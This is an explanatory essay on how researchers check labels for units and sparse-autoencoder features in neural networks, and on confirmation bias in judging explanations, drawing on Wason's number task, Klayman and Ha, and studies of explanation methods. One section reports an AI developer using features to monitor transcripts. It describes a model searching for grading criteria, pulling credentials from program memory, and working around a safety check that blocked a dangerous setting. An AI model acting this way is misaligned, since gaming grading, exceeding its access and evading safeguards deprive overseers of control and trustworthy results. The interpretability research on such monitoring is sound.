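# Validating human interpretations of learned concepts, and confirmation bias in judging explanations

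## Learned concepts, their labels, and what a label claims

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. A training procedure adjusts the network's many numerical weights, example by example, until the program makes few errors at its task. Nobody specifies which properties of the inputs the network should detect, but a network that sorts photographs or continues a text comes to respond in regular ways to some of them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks, attach short descriptions to the parts that respond, such as "dog faces" or "song titles". Validating an interpretation means finding out whether such a description is true. This is difficult because the people who check a description mostly rely on the same ability to spot patterns that was used to produce it.

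### How a unit gets its label

A *unit* is any internal quantity of a network that takes one value for each input. The simplest kind is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A weighted combination of many neurons is also a unit, and researchers call it a direction in activation space. A unit's *activation* is its value on a given input, and the unit *fires* when that value is high. Its *learned concept* is the property of inputs, if any, that it has come to track through training. The *label* is the description people give it.

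Take an invented case. A small language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) has trained on office email, and a researcher picks out one of its neurons. She runs the model over a few thousand messages, her *probe dataset*, and records the neuron's activation on each. Some of the values look like this:

| Message | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sorry for the late reply. | 9.2 |
| I apologise for the mix-up over the room. | 8.8 |
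| My apologies, I missed your call. | 8.5 |
| The 9:40 to Leeds leaves from platform 2. | 6.1 |
| The next train is at 10:15. | 5.8 |
| Thank you for lunch. | 0.3 |
| Here is the March invoice. | 0.0 |

A researcher can label a unit by sorting messages by activation, reading the few at the top of the list (the *top-activating examples*), and writing down what they share, such as "apologies". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the label-scoring methods of 19 earlier studies under one scheme. One method is to show top-activating examples to paid raters and ask whether the label describes them. Another is to take a dataset in which people have already marked the concept and measure how far the marks overlap with the unit's activations. A third is to have a language model predict the activations from the label and compare the predictions with the real ones.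 Each method yields an *alignment score*, a number for how well the unit's activity matches the human concept. The term is unrelated to whether an AI system's goals are aligned with anyone's.

The researcher stopped reading too early to see that her neuron also fires, less strongly, on train times. It is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A language model's features more plausibly exist as patterns of many neurons firing together than as single neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many largely unrelated patterns.

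The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the main attempt at a remedy, is a second network trained on the activations of the first while the first stays fixed. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Let h be the list of D activations in one layer. The SAE computes a code z = f(Wh + b), a list of K numbers with K much larger than D, and from the code a reconstruction ĥ = g(Vz + c). Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c so that ĥ comes close to h while only a few entries of z are active at once. The limit on active entries prevents the SAE from simply copying h into the wider code, so it has to represent each input with a few entries out of many. These entries, called features, are the new units to label. In the email model, one feature might respond to apologies and another to trains, but training does not guarantee this, because the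 objective rewards close reconstruction and few active entries, and no term in it refers to meaning.

### From image neurons to millions of features

The practice of naming units developed in work on image networks. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, highlights two techniques from 2017. In activation maximization, which Olah and colleagues made popular, a computer adjusts an image until it activates a chosen unit as much as possible, and a person then says what the image shows. In network dissection, Bau and colleagues compared the regions of a photograph where a unit fires with the regions that people had outlined as "wheel" or "grass". Language models had far more units than anyone could inspect, and researchers began using *automated interpretability*, in which a language model writes the labels and scores them. *Automatically Interpreting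 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to millions of SAE features across several models.

Anthropic used these labels to screen training transcripts when testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (April 2026). The company picked SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, ran them over samples of the transcripts, and flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation fell in the top one per cent of a reference set. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model was searching a file system for the grading criteria for its task. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model, lacking a tool to delete some files, decided to empty them instead.

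Researchers are already moving away from fixed labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that descriptions based on observed firings remain superficial, and they train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an analysis of model internals that uses a network to translate activations into free text at each point of a transcript. Researchers still have to check whether the text is true. In its April system card, Anthropic warned that its translator of this type may invent details.

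### Four claims in one label

A label such as "apologies" looks like a single statement. People use it to claim up to four things:

- (a) the unit fires on inputs of this kind;
- (b) it fires on nothing else;
- (c) the model uses the unit in this way;
- (d) a person who reads the label understands what the model has learned.

Suppose the email neuron fires on every apology in the dataset. Claim (a) then holds, and the trains refute claim (b).

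Suppose instead that the neuron activates only on apologies, and not on trains. The label then fits the inputs perfectly, but the model may still not use the neuron. To find out, the researcher holds the activation at zero while the model continues a batch of apologetic messages. If the model adds "It won't happen again" as often as before, claim (b) holds but claim (c) fails, because the neuron tracks apologies without contributing to what the model does with them.

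In another version of the story, setting the neuron to zero makes the promises disappear, so the model does use the neuron. A colleague reads the label "apologies" and concludes that the model has learned to detect regret. He expects the neuron to fire on "I feel sick about what I did to you" and not on "We apologise for any inconvenience". Both predictions are wrong, because the neuron responds to the wording of an apology, which is also what the researcher meant by her label. Claim (d) fails because the colleague has misunderstood the model, even though the label is true.

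Claims (a) and (b) are easy to confuse, and Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish them with a toy example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats. The neuron fires on every dog, but the label "dog" leaves out the cats it also fires on. The label "animal" covers everything that makes the neuron fire, but it also includes bears, monkeys and flamingos, which do not. A list of top-activating examples cannot fully establish either claim. If the examples are all apologies, the list shows that apologies produce the strongest firings, but not whether every apology makes the neuron fire or what causes the weaker firings.

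The same gaps appear in real models. Anthropic had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was processing text about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character mentioned it. A deception feature that fires on a novel about a swindler may well be correctly labeled, but its firing there isn't evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

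The evidence on the causal claim (c) is odder. In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched for them in the memory of a running program, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature, the model searched much less, not more, and often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but in that case the model never considered the risky step and went about the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate boost made the bad action more frequent before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the transgression and a negative connotation. Whether or not that is right, the feature affects behaviour in ways that no one could have predicted from its label.

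A second session cast doubt on claim (d). A safety check blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features for policy violation and secrecy fired, but Anthropic's free-text readouts described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. The company concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of the check and gave no sign that the model thought this was wrong. The readouts are fallible, so the case doesn't settle what the model "thought", but it shows how a reader could infer a guilty conscience from labels that mention only policy violation and secrecy.

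### No answer key: plausible and faithful explanations

An image classifier can be checked against a test set of correctly labeled pictures. Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that research on explanations generally has no equivalent. Nobody specifies in advance what a given unit will learn to track. Designers do fix the meaning of some units, such as a classifier's output units, but these are not the units people are curious about.

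Half of the comparison is exact, because anyone with access to the network can measure how strongly the email neuron fired on "Sorry, who is this?" The other half is a judgement about whether that message is an apology, and it comes from a rater, a dataset that other people labelled, or a language model that learned from human writing. Generous and strict raters will disagree about whether the message supports the label, and no fact about the network can settle the disagreement. The human judgement being tested therefore also supplies the evidence, which makes it easy for confirmation bias to affect the result. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes.

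Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction that the field now uses for this problem. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model does. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly based its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights are random and don't show how the model reached its answers. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is most dangerous when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend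 and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People's judgements reflect how convincing they find an explanation. They cannot tell whether it is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to people's opinions. If a person reads the label "apologies" and predicts, message by message, where the neuron will fire, the predictions can be checked against the recorded activations without asking the person whether the label is good. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list a similar procedure, in which people use an explanation to guess the model's decisions, among the existing tests of faithfulness. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be either faithful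 or not. Because an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how far one can rely on it and for which inputs. That seems the only reasonable standard for a label of one or two words.

### Do single units hold human concepts at all?

The discussion so far assumes that the unit has a concept for the label to name, which Freiesleben doubts. He grants that networks perform well and probably learn some human concepts, along with some that no human uses, but he disputes that they keep the human ones in single units. On his definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. These conditions are in effect claims (a) and (c), and he finds the evidence for both weak.

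Freiesleben's main example is network dissection, which compares the region where a unit fires with the region that people outlined for a concept. Even the best units shown had an overlap of only about 30 per cent, and the method counted a unit as a detector from 4 per cent upwards. Only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset matched any unit, while some matched many, with up to 37 units for "airplane" in one network. In follow-up work, removing units reduced the network's performance on the class in question by around 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to airplane recognition. This remains a guess, because removing a few units would also cause only small losses if many units contribute to recognizing the class.

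He is also critical of activation maximization. Three runs on the same unit, with slightly different settings, produced images in which people saw cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Freiesleben and König add a more general reason for doubt. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other, but a network that only has to sort pictures is under no such pressure. Some common training methods even penalise reliance on individual neurons.

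The opposing view has evidence beyond striking images. Olah and colleagues examined a large number of neurons and hold that units store separate concepts and that similar concepts arise in any network that learns a given task. Bau and colleagues found that mixing the units of a layer with each other reduces their match with human concepts, which should not happen if individual units were no more meaningful than mixtures of them. The philosopher Räz, whom Freiesleben discusses, finds such evidence compelling, although he too wants a greater variety of methods.

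Researchers who work with SAEs can accept much of this criticism, because it applies mainly to neurons, which they no longer expect to have one meaning each. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features are easier to interpret, and closer to having a single meaning, than the units found by comparable methods. That comparison relies on automated interpretability scores, so any flaws in the scores affect it too. The steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview come nearer to what Freiesleben asked for, because changing one feature changed the model's behavior.

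How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Anthropic's staff read the most worrying groups of flagged transcripts themselves, so even a loose label is useful if it leads a reviewer to the right transcript. The 2023 paper describes a much larger ambition, "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features in terms that people understand, to guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. That guarantee would require all four claims to hold for every feature on the list.

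## Confirmation bias in judging explanations

Anyone who checks a label starts with a hypothesis about the unit, often their own. Psychologists have studied people in this position since about 1960, mostly with number puzzles and political questions. More recently, computer scientists have studied how people judge explanations of what AI systems do. The experiments suggest several ways a wrong label could pass an honest check. They also show that testing a guess on cases that fit it is often sensible, despite the habit's bad reputation.

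### Searching, reading and remembering

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it, even when they are honest. Suppose the researcher with the email neuron has settled on the label "apologies" and wants to check it. If she tests the model only on fifty more apologies, her search is biased because it excludes train times. If the neuron then fires on "Unfortunately the room is taken" and she counts this as an apology, but would have called it a plain refusal if the neuron hadn't fired, she has interpreted an ambiguous message to fit her label. If a month later she remembers the apologies but not the 9:40 to Leeds, her memory is biased.

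The evidence on memory is mixed. Snyder and Cantor asked people to read a profile of a woman who sometimes behaved like an introvert and sometimes like an extrovert. Readers who considered her for a job as a librarian later recalled more of her introverted behaviour, and those who considered her for a job selling property recalled more of her extroverted behaviour. Other experiments support the rival prediction that people remember surprising details better because they stand out. Biased memory matters less when studying units than in daily life, because the computer stores every activation and the researcher can look again. Bias in how the researcher searches for evidence and interprets it is harder to prevent.

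People show *belief bias* when they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives an example from earlier research. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the equally valid one about cats, because its conclusion contradicts what they know. A rater would show belief bias if she accepted the label "apologies" because she thought an email model must have learned about apologies. She could do this even if she hadn't proposed the label or looked for support for it.

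*Pareidolia* is seeing patterns in noise, such as faces in clouds, and it requires no prior belief. Even if ten messages made a unit fire for no common reason, a researcher may notice that they all sound slightly impatient and label the unit accordingly. Confirmation bias can then keep her from finding out that the label describes no real pattern. Comparing her unit with random ones may expose the mistake. The comparison is less useful if she has noticed a real pattern but described it wrongly, as most people did in the best-known early experiment on confirmation bias.

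### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and after each set Wason said whether it obeyed the rule. The students kept a written record so they didn't have to rely on memory, and were told to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

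Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and nine of them later announced at least one more wrong rule. One student never announced a rule.

The wrong rules were natural guesses, and the students had evidence for them. A student who suspects "up in twos" tries 8, 10, 12 and hears that it fits. She tries 20, 22, 24 and hears the same, because every set that goes up in twos also goes up. She can discover her mistake only by trying a set that breaks her own rule and still gets a yes, such as 1, 4, 9. Wason counted how often each student's sets clashed with the reasons the student had given, and how often they agreed. The ratio of clashes to agreements averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no clashing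 set at all. The 22 had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with eight for the six who were right. For 18 of the 22, the reason for the first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

In more than half the cases, the next set of numbers that participants proposed after announcing a wrong rule still obeyed the rule Wason had just rejected. One 19-year-old student first announced that you start with any number and add two each time. When Wason rejected this, she announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, then that you always add the same number. The sets she had used in support, such as 2, 6, 10 and 3, 10, 17, were all equally spaced, so she had described much the same pattern three times. Wason compares this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip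 in its wording. A researcher who changes a unit's label from "apologies" to "expressions of regret" and then to "contrite language" may likewise feel that she is revising it, although nearly the same emails fit all three labels.

Wason concluded from one puzzle given to 29 students that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task does not look scientific. This is limited evidence for such a broad claim. He had chosen the rule so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead, and he granted that some students, used to number-series questions with one right answer, may not have realised that several rules could fit. Of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule on their next try. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) agrees that most people in such experiments fail to consider alternative hypotheses. It adds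 that people can find the rule without trying to refute their guess, and it offers evidence that they use another rational strategy, counterfactual reasoning.

### When positive testing works, and when it cannot

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, doubt that such behaviour deserves the name of bias. On their account, people follow a *positive test strategy*. They try cases in which they expect to find the property, or they take cases that they know have it and check whether the hypothesis fits. Whether this can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Take the toy neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats and on nothing else:

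| Label | Testing a picture that fits the label | Testing a picture that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" (too narrow) | can never expose the error | a cat makes the neuron fire |
| "animals" (too broad) | a flamingo leaves the neuron silent | can never expose the error |
| "pets" (partly right) | a goldfish leaves the neuron silent | a stray cat makes the neuron fire |
| "dogs and cats" (right) | no error to expose | no error to expose |

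A researcher doesn't know beforehand which row she is in. She can still work out which kind of picture is more likely to show that she is wrong. Let p(T) be the share of all inputs on which a unit fires, and p(G) the share that fit the guessed label. Let z₊ be the share of fitting inputs that leave the unit silent, and z₋ the share of non-fitting inputs that make it fire. Every firing comes from either a fitting or a non-fitting input, so

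p(T) = p(G)(1 − z₊) + (1 − p(G))z₋.

If the label is about the right size, p(G) and p(T) are equal. Calling both of them p and rearranging gives

z₊ / z₋ = (1 − p) / p.

Whenever p is below one half, a fitting input is more likely to expose an error than a non-fitting one, and the difference is much larger for rare properties. Suppose a unit fires on one input in a hundred, and the label also covers one in a hundred but is wrong about half of them. Each fitting input has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the error, and each non-fitting input has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. Ten fitting inputs will almost certainly include a counterexample, while ten non-fitting inputs have about a 5 per cent chance of including one.

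Klayman and Ha think that most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern rare things, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than one per cent of people. Sparse-autoencoder features are also rare, because training allows only a few to be active on any one input. Testing a feature's label on inputs that fit the label is therefore a reasonable start.

The strategy fails when the true rule is broader than the guess. The label covers only part of what makes the unit fire, so z₊ is zero and inputs that fit the label can never refute it. Wason's students were in this position, as is the manufacturer Klayman and Ha imagine, who believes he should advertise on television when any visual medium would work. As long as he buys only television time, his sales will keep fitting his belief. Of the four claims people make with a label, fitting inputs can test claim (a), that the unit fires on inputs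 of this kind, but not claim (b), that it fires on nothing else.

Labels can easily be too narrow for the same reason the students' rules were. The numbers 2, 4, 6 are increasing, but they are also even and equally spaced. Someone who has seen only a few striking examples cannot tell which shared properties matter, and tends to think of the most specific description first.

Researchers can catch a label that is too narrow by using the other half of the positive test strategy, which was not available to Wason's students. They pick inputs on which the unit fired and check whether the label fits them, instead of picking inputs that fit the label. If a unit fires on all formal writing, and legal texts make up a fifth of that writing, four out of five randomly chosen firings will contradict the label "legal text". Reading the top-activating examples is only a weak test of this kind, because it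 leaves out the weaker firings.

The wording of the answers can also help. Klayman and Ha recount how Tweney and colleagues made Wason's task much easier by replacing "yes" and "no" with "DAX" (for an increasing set of numbers) and "MED" (for any other set). Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to fall outside their rule. But they now had two rules to discover, and while looking for examples of each they came across the sets that refuted their first guess. Someone labelling a unit could similarly describe the inputs that don't activate it as carefully as those that do.

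Real units are noisier than a rule about numbers. A unit that tracks legal text may not activate on the occasional contract, so a success is some evidence for the label, but one exception does not refute it. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases and reach nearly the same advice, which is to choose the test whose chance of exposing an error most exceeds the error rate that even the best possible label would have. One can then calculate how much the result should change one's confidence in the label.

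### Legal text or formal writing?

Suppose a unit has fired on several contracts, and a researcher is considering two labels for it. Label H is "legal text", and label R is "formal writing", which includes legal texts, diplomatic letters and academic prose. She considers the two equally likely, so the odds of H to R are 1:1. By Bayes' rule, each time she sees a result, she should multiply the odds by the probability of that result if H is true, divided by its probability if R is true.

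She runs ten more legal texts through the model, and the unit fires on all of them. A legal text makes the unit fire with probability 0.9 under either label, so each firing multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and after ten firings the odds are still 1:1. Then she tries one formal but non-legal text, such as a letter of condolence from an embassy.

| Evidence | Probability if H is true | Probability if R is true | Odds afterwards, from 1:1 |
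|---|---|---|---|
| Ten legal texts, the unit fires on each | 0.9 each | 0.9 each | 1:1 |
| One formal, non-legal text, the unit stays silent | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5:1 for H |
| One formal, non-legal text, the unit fires | 0.05 | 0.9 | 18:1 for R |

The unit's response to one letter can distinguish H from R, which its responses to ten contracts could not. H now has a probability of about 90 per cent if the unit stays silent, and R has a probability of about 95 per cent if it fires.

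The ten contracts are strong evidence for H against a different rival, the idea that the unit fires on a random five per cent of texts. Each firing now multiplies the odds in favour of H by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and ten of them multiply the odds by more than three trillion. The researcher has excellent grounds for thinking that the unit has something to do with legal texts, but none for preferring "legal" to "formal". It would be natural to mistake confidence in the first conclusion for confidence in the second.

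Testing texts that are not legal is not enough either. The unit should stay silent on a shopping list under both labels, so ten silent shopping lists would also leave the odds at 1:1. Klayman and Ha warn against confusing cases where one expects a "no" with cases that are likely to prove one wrong. The embassy's letter is informative because H and R lead to different predictions about it, and the researcher has to have thought of R to find such a text.

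### Reading mixed evidence

The calculation assumes that the researcher decided beforehand that the letter is not a legal text. Suppose the unit fires, and she then thinks that embassies write with a good deal of legal care. If she counts the letter as an eleventh legal text, the odds go back to 1:1, and the evidence she was right to seek out no longer helps her choose between the explanations.

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment on biased reading in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design and results alongside their own replication. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents with firm, consistent views. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The studies used different methods, and the experimenters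 varied which method went with which finding. For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result, then a description of the method with criticisms of it, and gave ratings on a scale from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study was carried out, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same split. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points against it.

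The bare results had not had this effect. After the card reporting deterrence, both groups moved a little towards the death penalty, and after the opposite card they moved a little away from it. They diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, when supporters reported that even the study finding no deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour. More detail may have given people more to argue with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a process that would explain this. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

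Researchers have since disputed the most famous part of the finding, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got ratings very similar to those in the original study. But the original experiment had no control condition and relied on people's own reports of how their opinions had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that polarisation was real but infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarisation, where it occurs, is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

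The double standard in judging quality has held up much better than the polarisation, and it is the part that matters for labels. It is sometimes justified. Someone who has seen a unit fire on four hundred apologies and nothing else has good reason to suspect her data when the unit fires on a train time. But she introduces bias if she checks only the messages that contradict her label and not equally doubtful ones that support it.

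### How people judge explanations of AI predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well explanations help people use an image classifier, in 19 online studies with a total of 950 participants. It compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that contributed to the classifier's answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image with *prototypes*, small patches of training images that the model has learned to treat as typical of a class.

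In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Some studies used pictures of birds and others used photographs of various objects. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed.

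| Method and pictures | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

If the explanations were good at revealing mistakes, there would be a large gap between the two columns. The widest gap, for ProtoPNet, is just under 20 percentage points, and the gap for BagNet on varied objects is less than two.

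Kim and colleagues attribute the high figures for wrong predictions to confirmation bias, but their design does not fully support this. They had no condition without explanations, because with the names hidden those participants would have had nothing to go on. It is therefore unknown how often the same people would have accepted a bare prediction, perhaps because they assume that computers are usually right. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend when the prediction appeared. And since each study had only 50 participants, who varied widely, the three lowest figures for wrong predictions are statistically compatible with 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The safer conclusion is that these explanations did little to discourage people from accepting wrong answers.

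A second task prevented participants from accepting every explanation. They saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When the model had classified the bird correctly, participants chose correctly 71 per cent of the time with GradCAM, 55 per cent with ProtoPNet, 46 per cent with BagNet and 34 per cent with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly only 26 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 32 per cent with BagNet. So people could often recognise a good explanation when they could compare it with alternatives, but they were little help in catching the model's errors.

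Participants still valued the explanations. For a low-risk use such as identifying birds for study, they wanted a model without explanations to be about 6 per cent more accurate, on average, before they would switch to it. For a high-risk use such as autonomous driving, they wanted it to be about 11 per cent more accurate. Their confidence in their own understanding fell slightly after they saw their scores.

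González and colleagues studied the other source of error, people's existing beliefs. They used language models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a short Wikipedia passage. One model did this well. They trained another to follow an odd rule, always choosing the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Participants predicted which phrase the model would choose, right or wrong, and saw its actual choice after each prediction. Some participants got no explanation. For the others, the researchers highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the model's choice according to one of two methods: gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or integrated gradients, a refinement that adds up these measurements along a path from a reference input to the real one.

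The experiment had 123 participants. The results below leave out each person's first 15 attempts as practice. Each figure is the share of attempts in which participants correctly predicted the model's choice.

| | Good model | Odd model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without explanations, people predicting the odd model's answers chose the true answer 48 per cent of the time and the model's actual answer 16 per cent, although they had repeatedly watched it choose something else. They kept predicting what a sensible reader would do. Highlighting helped them a great deal, but the better method depended on the model. A researcher who tested only the good model, as earlier evaluations mostly had, would have recommended integrated gradients. Plain gradients did better by 11 percentage points with the odd model, where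 common sense was no help.

The second experiment produced a larger reversal. Its 48 participants saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better in practice. Between the good model and the odd one, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. González and colleagues then replaced the odd model with a mediocre but ordinary one. Participants still chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with gradients, but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, no better than guessing. In about half of the comments on integrated gradients, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The researchers leave open whether those words were the more faithful account of the model. If they were, participants had marked down a faithful explanation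 because it seemed implausible.

These participants were crowd workers, and González and colleagues suspect that such workers rely on prior beliefs more than most people, since they earn more by working fast and time pressure makes belief bias worse. Engineers who debug models for a living might do better with integrated gradients. But the experiments strongly support testing any explanation, including a unit's label, on some cases where the behaviour goes against common sense, because a person can predict the sensible cases without learning anything from the explanation.

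### From single predictions to units

All of this evidence about AI concerns explanations of single predictions, such as why a classifier chose one species for one photograph. Even the participants who compared whole models did so from explanations of individual answers, and nobody judged the label of a unit. Kim and colleagues left out methods that explain a network's component parts because they wanted to study people who make decisions with an AI system's help. The argument that confirmation bias does damage when people judge labels therefore depends on analogy with these experiments and the older ones.

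Labelling a unit is in some respects closer to Wason's task than to judging a classifier, because the researcher invents the hypothesis and chooses which cases to try, whereas the participants in HIVE judged what they were shown. Ambiguity is also a bigger problem for labels, because raters have no correct answer to check against when deciding whether a curt email counts as an apology.

People may show confirmation bias about units as well as about the death penalty, even though hardly anyone has strong feelings about a neuron. In an experiment with a story about a theft, people who suspected one of the characters rated statements that supported his guilt as more important than statements that conflicted with it, although they had no stake in whether he was guilty. A researcher who has spent a month on a label, or built a paper around it, has more at stake than they did.

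The HIVE result closest to units concerns prototypes. ProtoTree scores how strongly part of a picture resembles a prototype, much as a unit takes a value on an input. Kim and colleagues had participants rate the same resemblances by eye, and the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. This mismatch in perception is not in itself confirmation bias, but it means that a person who names what she sees in a prototype may be naming something the model does not measure.

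## Choosing the examples a label is based on

Even a rater with no favourite hypothesis has to name a unit from a limited set of examples, and any such set fits more than one label. Someone also has to choose the examples, and two careful people can name the same unit differently because they looked at different inputs.

### Any set of examples fits many labels

The logical problem would remain if nobody had any biases. It runs as follows:

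1. A researcher knows a unit's activation only on the inputs she has run, and their number is finite.
2. For any label that fits all those inputs, someone can construct another that agrees with it on every one of them and disagrees on some input she has not run.
3. The recorded activations fit both labels equally well, so they give her no reason to prefer either.
4. If she does prefer one, her reason must come from somewhere other than the activations.

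If the email neuron had fired on every apology in the probe dataset and on nothing else, the label "apologies" would fit every recorded activation. So would "apologies in the emails tested so far, and invoices in all others", though nobody would propose that label.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about science in 1955 with an invented word, *grue*. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald that miners dig up after the date.

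W. V. Quine described a harder version of this problem in 1960. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and she writes down "rabbit". Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, restates Quine's claim that she could equally take the word to apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief slices of a rabbit's life, with almost no effect on which sentences are true. Pointing doesn't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "same", and she could translate it as "part of the same animal as".

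The two puzzles call for different responses when a researcher is labeling a unit. If two labels differ like "green" and "grue", they give different predictions for some input, and she can choose between them by running the network on that input. This test doesn't work for labels that differ like "rabbit" and "rabbit part", because their predictions are always the same. For example, an image unit that fires on triangles with three equal sides also fires on triangles with three equal angles, because they are the same triangles. Both labels correctly describe when the unit fires, so no picture can distinguish them. But the researcher has evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, because she can trace how the network computes the unit's value and see whether it depends on edges or on corners.

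### Simplicity, natural categories and networks

Goodman's answer to the objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" is that simplicity depends on the language one starts with. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents his argument. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse of "grue", so that something bleen is blue before the date and green after it. People who grew up with these two words could simply say "emeralds are grue", but to say what we mean by "green" they would need the longer phrase "grue before the date and bleen afterwards". The paper does not claim to solve the riddle, but it sensibly adds that people who define their basic words in ways that fit the world poorly should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions.

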